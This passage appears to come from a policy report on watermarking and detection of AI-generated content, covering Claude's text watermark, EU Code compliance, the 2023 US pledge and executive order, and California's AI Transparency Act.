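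Many users objected that the watermark would make Claude's writing worse. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) reports that the technology writer John Gruber called it unacceptable to sacrifice "an iota of clarity" to embed hidden clues. Others feared that the mark secretly identified them. Some called it useless because anyone could remove it, and others complained that users had no way to avoid it. A tool that promised to remove the mark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

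Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the complaint that watermarking lowers the quality of text in *Watermarks Without Verification*. They could not switch off Claude's watermark for comparison, so they used the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. For 500 prompts, they compared marked answers with unmarked ones, and two unmarked runs with each other. The watermark changed the prose no more than rerunning the prompt did. An AI judge that did not know which answers were marked preferred marked and unmarked answers about equally often.

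The results for code were slightly worse. On 364 programming problems, watermarking raised one model's success rate from 61.4% to 61.8% and lowered the other's from 63.8% to 60.7%. The fear that watermarks badly damage code therefore looks exaggerated, though a three-point loss would matter to a programmer.

Detection was the bigger weakness. With a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught only 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens, the length at which the Code's duty begins, and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. On computer code it did barely better than chance. Rijo gives a much higher figure for OpenAI's watermark, about 80% at 200 tokens. Claude's deployed version may also do better, because Nemecek and colleagues used small models and a simple detector, and outsiders do not know Anthropic's settings.

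Outsiders also cannot check the assurance that Claude's mark does not identify anyone. The published method carries no user information, but a company could give each customer a separate key and identify the customer by finding the key that matches. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but only an audit of its keys could rule it out, and no body is accredited to do one.

Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release matched samples with and without the watermark and to disclose their settings. They also call for accredited audits, a common test and a common way to query detectors. Their claim that the Code specifies nothing on these matters is too harsh, since it sets a deadline for connecting detectors. But their complaint about testing is fair, because the Code lets companies assess their own work for now.

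Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude's mark can appear in text that the model only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic replies that Claude chooses few words in a light edit, often too few for detection. Both can be right, because Claude chooses more words in a heavier edit and so leaves a stronger mark, even though the argument may still be the person's own.

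### Compliance since August 2026

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. By 18 November, 266 had signed, including 103 that signed the section on marking and detection, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list. The Act still applies to their generative systems in the EU, but they have not committed to the Code's free detectors.

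Anthropic extended its watermark to several older models from 3 November, according to KIberblick's *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (2026). But Anthropic says text from six older models may lack a reliable watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anyone who wants unmarked text from those models may therefore only need to change a setting.

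Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI's watermark covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, mainly in Europe. An essay that a student in the United States generates with ChatGPT would therefore normally carry no watermark, while one generated with Claude could carry one anywhere.

Neither company gives the general public a text detector. Anthropic offers a free public checker for the signed metadata in files, but it limits watermark detection to eligible organisations, such as schools and fact-checkers, and selected businesses. The Code permits this restriction. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public lacked effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule*).

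The 2025 survey *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. The survey predates the marking duty, so it doesn't show how many companies now comply.

Enforcement has barely begun. Poland opened the EU's first fully established national AI enforcement office on 28 October 2026, with powers to inspect companies, fine them and order them to stop using a system, according to 凤凰网. Common technical standards for marking and detection are still unfinished. An inspector can easily establish that a company adds no mark, but proving that a weak watermark falls short of what is technically feasible will be much harder.

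## The 2023 US executive order and the American rules after it

The 2023 executive order did not require companies to release a detector. California's AI Transparency Act does, but only for images, audio and video. Companies that fail to release one face a fine, but their models can stay on the market.

### The companies' pledge and the Senate hearing

In July 2023, seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. One was to mark AI-generated sound and pictures with watermarks, provenance data (information about where a file came from) or both. This commitment did not cover systems released before a company's marking was ready, or content that people can easily tell from reality, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

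Knott and colleagues called this a good initiative but objected that it omitted text and specified a mechanism instead of a result. The second objection is only partly fair, because the companies also promised tools or APIs (which let other software use a tool automatically) for checking whether their own systems had made a given item. They did not promise that the public could use these tools for free or that the tools would meet any standard of accuracy. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis of a state bill, quotes the pledge at length.

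Bengio and Russell testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee the same month, alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Knott and colleagues report that much of the conversation was about identifying AI content, including detection tools and wider systems for tracking where all content comes from. They do not mention Bengio or Russell proposing the release condition. The hearing shows that two of the proposal's authors had senators' attention, but not that senators took up the proposal.

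### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Three of its provisions deal with identifying AI content:

- Section 4.5(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to report on existing and possible future methods for labelling and detecting it.
- Section 4.5(b) told the Secretary to turn this into guidance, together with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies.
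- Section 10.1(b)(viii) told OMB's director to recommend reasonable steps for agencies to watermark or otherwise label the output of generative AI.

Knott and colleagues concede that none of this bound companies, but they expected government purchasing and civil lawsuits to put indirect pressure on them. For example, an agency that has to label its AI-generated leaflets will prefer a supplier whose system adds the label. Someone suing an AI company might cite federal guidance as evidence of what a careful company does. Both effects are plausible, but neither would provide teachers or journalists with a detection tool.

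The 2024 follow-up also says that the proposal, along with allied efforts, was "influential in shaping some new legal and organisational directives" in the EU and the US. There is little evidence of this for the executive order. The journal article appeared online on 28 October, two days before Biden signed the order, so any influence must have come from the July report or from conversations. The order also has none of the proposal's distinctive features: the duty on the maker, the release condition and the free public tool. Both the order and the proposal address watermarks and detection, but so did the companies' pledge, three months before the order.

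The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its report on synthetic content, AI 100-4, in November 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the planned topics included tracking the origin of content, labelling and detecting synthetic content, and testing the software that does so. Companies could use the report as a technical reference but did not have to follow it. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which removed the instructions that Knott and colleagues had hoped would influence government purchasing.

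Federal policy has since moved back towards voluntary commitments. *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), an August briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes federal efforts on synthetic media as still at an early stage. In late September, AI executives met Trump to endorse an approach favouring self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

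### How California dropped text

California's BOT Act of 2018 requires bots to identify themselves in certain commercial and political uses. The 2023 article cites this law as an example of what existing rules miss, because people often see AI content after someone has copied it elsewhere, where no bot is present to identify itself.

State Senator Josh Becker's bill SB 942, which became the AI Transparency Act, was much closer to the proposal. The March 2024 draft would have required large providers to offer a public tool for checking whether text, images, video or audio came wholly or partly from their systems. The state's technology department would have kept a public register with a link to each tool. A teacher would still have had to try the tools one by one, but the register would have made it easier to build the combined tool that Knott and colleagues wanted.

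A coalition of business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the draft. It argued that companies could not comply because no program could watermark text. That was wrong, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues had published a text watermark the year before. The coalition could more accurately have objected that text watermarks rarely survive rewording, which is still true. It also cited University of Maryland researchers who had broken all the watermarking methods then available and put fake marks on images.

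Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, supported other parts of the bill but opposed the detection tool. It noted that one commercial detector had labeled sections of the US Constitution as AI-written, and warned that such tools would often lead to accusations against people who are not native English speakers. This is a good argument against forensic detection, but it is weaker against a provider's own tool, which can look for a mark the provider put there. Becker replied that watermarks would not prevent all abuse but would offer some protection.

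The legislature passed the bill later in 2024 without the text requirement or the register. Legislators probably dropped the text requirement because the industry objected, although the statute includes no reasons for the change.

### What the Act requires

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed it to 2 August 2026. Eight weeks after the Act took effect, another bill, SB 1000, rewrote much of it with immediate effect. The table compares both versions with the 2023 proposal, using the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026).

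| | 2023 proposal | Act from 2 August 2026 | Act since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must offer a tool | Developers of foundation models for public use | Makers of generative systems with over 1 million monthly users | Makers of any generative system publicly accessible in California |
| Content covered | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video |
| Tool | Reliable detector, free to everyone | Free "AI detection tool" | Free "disclosure verification tool", which a third party may run |
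| Visible label | Not part of the rule | Provider must offer it as an option | No duty |
| If the tool is missing | No public release | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

Removing the user threshold brought the Act closer to the proposal. Under the first version, a new image generator could operate without a tool until it had a million monthly users. Now it must have one from the first day of public access. But nobody has to approve the tool beforehand, and the Act sets no error rate. Its main check on quality is that providers must collect user feedback and act on what is relevant. California also adopted a framework for state-recognised AI auditors in 2026, as WilmerHale reports, but the AI Transparency Act does not require an auditor to test the tool.

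The tool's new name reflects how it is likely to work. Providers must put a hidden "latent disclosure" into each image, video or audio file. It records the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, whether the system created or altered the content, and a unique identifier. The tool can then read the disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that the tool must still let users assess whether the content came from the provider's system. However, a tool that only reads disclosures will find nothing once somebody has removed them.

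The Act therefore requires the disclosure to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Signed metadata alone would be unlikely to meet that standard, because people can strip it from a file. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes a more durable combination, in which a tool can use an invisible watermark or a fingerprint to find a copy of the metadata stored elsewhere. For example, if a watermark survives a screenshot, a tool can still use it to find that copy.

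Marks can also produce false positives. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000, warns that someone could run a real photograph through an AI system that changes nothing except to add a watermark, then use the watermark to discredit the photograph. SB 1000 exempts minor changes such as cropping, resizing and colour adjustment, but this reduces the risk only if the provider's software can recognise that a change is minor.

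Becker argued for dropping the optional visible label because people may assume that unlabelled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for consumers to learn where something came from. The objection has merit, since a hidden disclosure helps only people who check for it or whose apps do.

Every tool must have an API, so an outside developer could build a combined checker for pictures, sound and video. The privacy rules are stricter than any in the 2023 article. A provider may not collect or keep personal information from users or their uploads beyond what the Act strictly requires. The provider may restrict access to prevent malicious use, which could hinder people who use a detector to practise removing marks.

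The fines are small for a large company. A single violation lasting a year would cost 365 × $5,000, or about $1.8 million, far below the EU's maximum fine. The total could be much larger if a court counted each unmarked image separately, which the Act neither requires nor rules out. Only the state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, and Morgan Lewis notes that private individuals cannot.

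The Act does not help a Californian teacher who suspects that an essay was written by AI. The Assembly committee says it is far less clear how to watermark text than images or video. American readers may still benefit from European law. In 2024 Knott and colleagues predicted a "Brussels effect", in which companies that build detection into a generator for the EU would use the same generator elsewhere. For text, this prediction has been about half right, since Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide but OpenAI watermarks text mainly in Europe.

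### Licences, hosting sites and platforms

Under the original Act, a provider that licensed its system to another company had to require the licensee by contract to keep the marking. The provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled the marking.

SB 1000 replaced this with a longer procedure. The provider must tell licensees about their duties under the Act. If it learns that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A licensee that receives a warning has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If it does neither, the provider must inform the attorney general. This could work well for paying business customers, but it does little about open-weight models, because the developer often does not know who has altered a downloaded copy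 and has no duty to find out.

Under AB 853, from 1 January 2027, a website that offers the code or weights of generative systems for download may not knowingly make available a system that does not place the required disclosures. A repository that knew an image generator added no marks would have to take it down. This is the closest the Act comes to a release condition, and it applies to public repositories such as Hugging Face, whose coverage the 2023 article left open. But the rule does not require detectors, and users could still delete the marking code after downloading the model.

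From the same date, social media platforms, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must check content for provenance data in standard formats and show users what they find, and they must not knowingly strip it out. In 2024, Knott and colleagues recommended a stronger rule that would require social media companies to run reliable detectors, when these exist, on everything people post and flag the AI content. In California, a platform that finds no provenance data does not have to look further. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must make new devices embed similar information by default.

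### Links to the proposal and legal risks

The March 2024 draft closely resembles the 2023 proposal, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee says that the bill "largely models" the AI Labeling Act of 2023, a federal bill from Senators Schatz and Kennedy. The committee's analysis also discusses the EU's AI Act, the companies' pledge and Biden's order, but it doesn't mention the proposal. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1000 doesn't mention it either.

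There is better evidence that California influenced Europe. Pedreschi, who co-wrote the proposal, and the other two leaders of the EU working group on marking and detection said the California law had played "an instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate the EU Code's rules. Their statement appears in a press release from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), whose title gives a date one day before the statutory one. Politicians' press releases tend to include generous praise, but there was clearly some coordination. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reports that California timed its start date to coincide with the EU's.

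The Assembly committee reports that legal proceedings have blocked two Californian laws from 2024 on election deepfakes. One required platforms to remove or label them, and the other banned people from distributing certain deceptive election material. The AI Transparency Act is probably less exposed to a free-speech challenge because it does not stop anyone from publishing, although companies can also challenge laws that compel disclosure. If a court struck down one of the duties that AB 853 added, a clause in that bill would preserve the rest. Congress could also override state law, and WilmerHale describes growing tension between California's approach and the federal government's preference for self-regulation.
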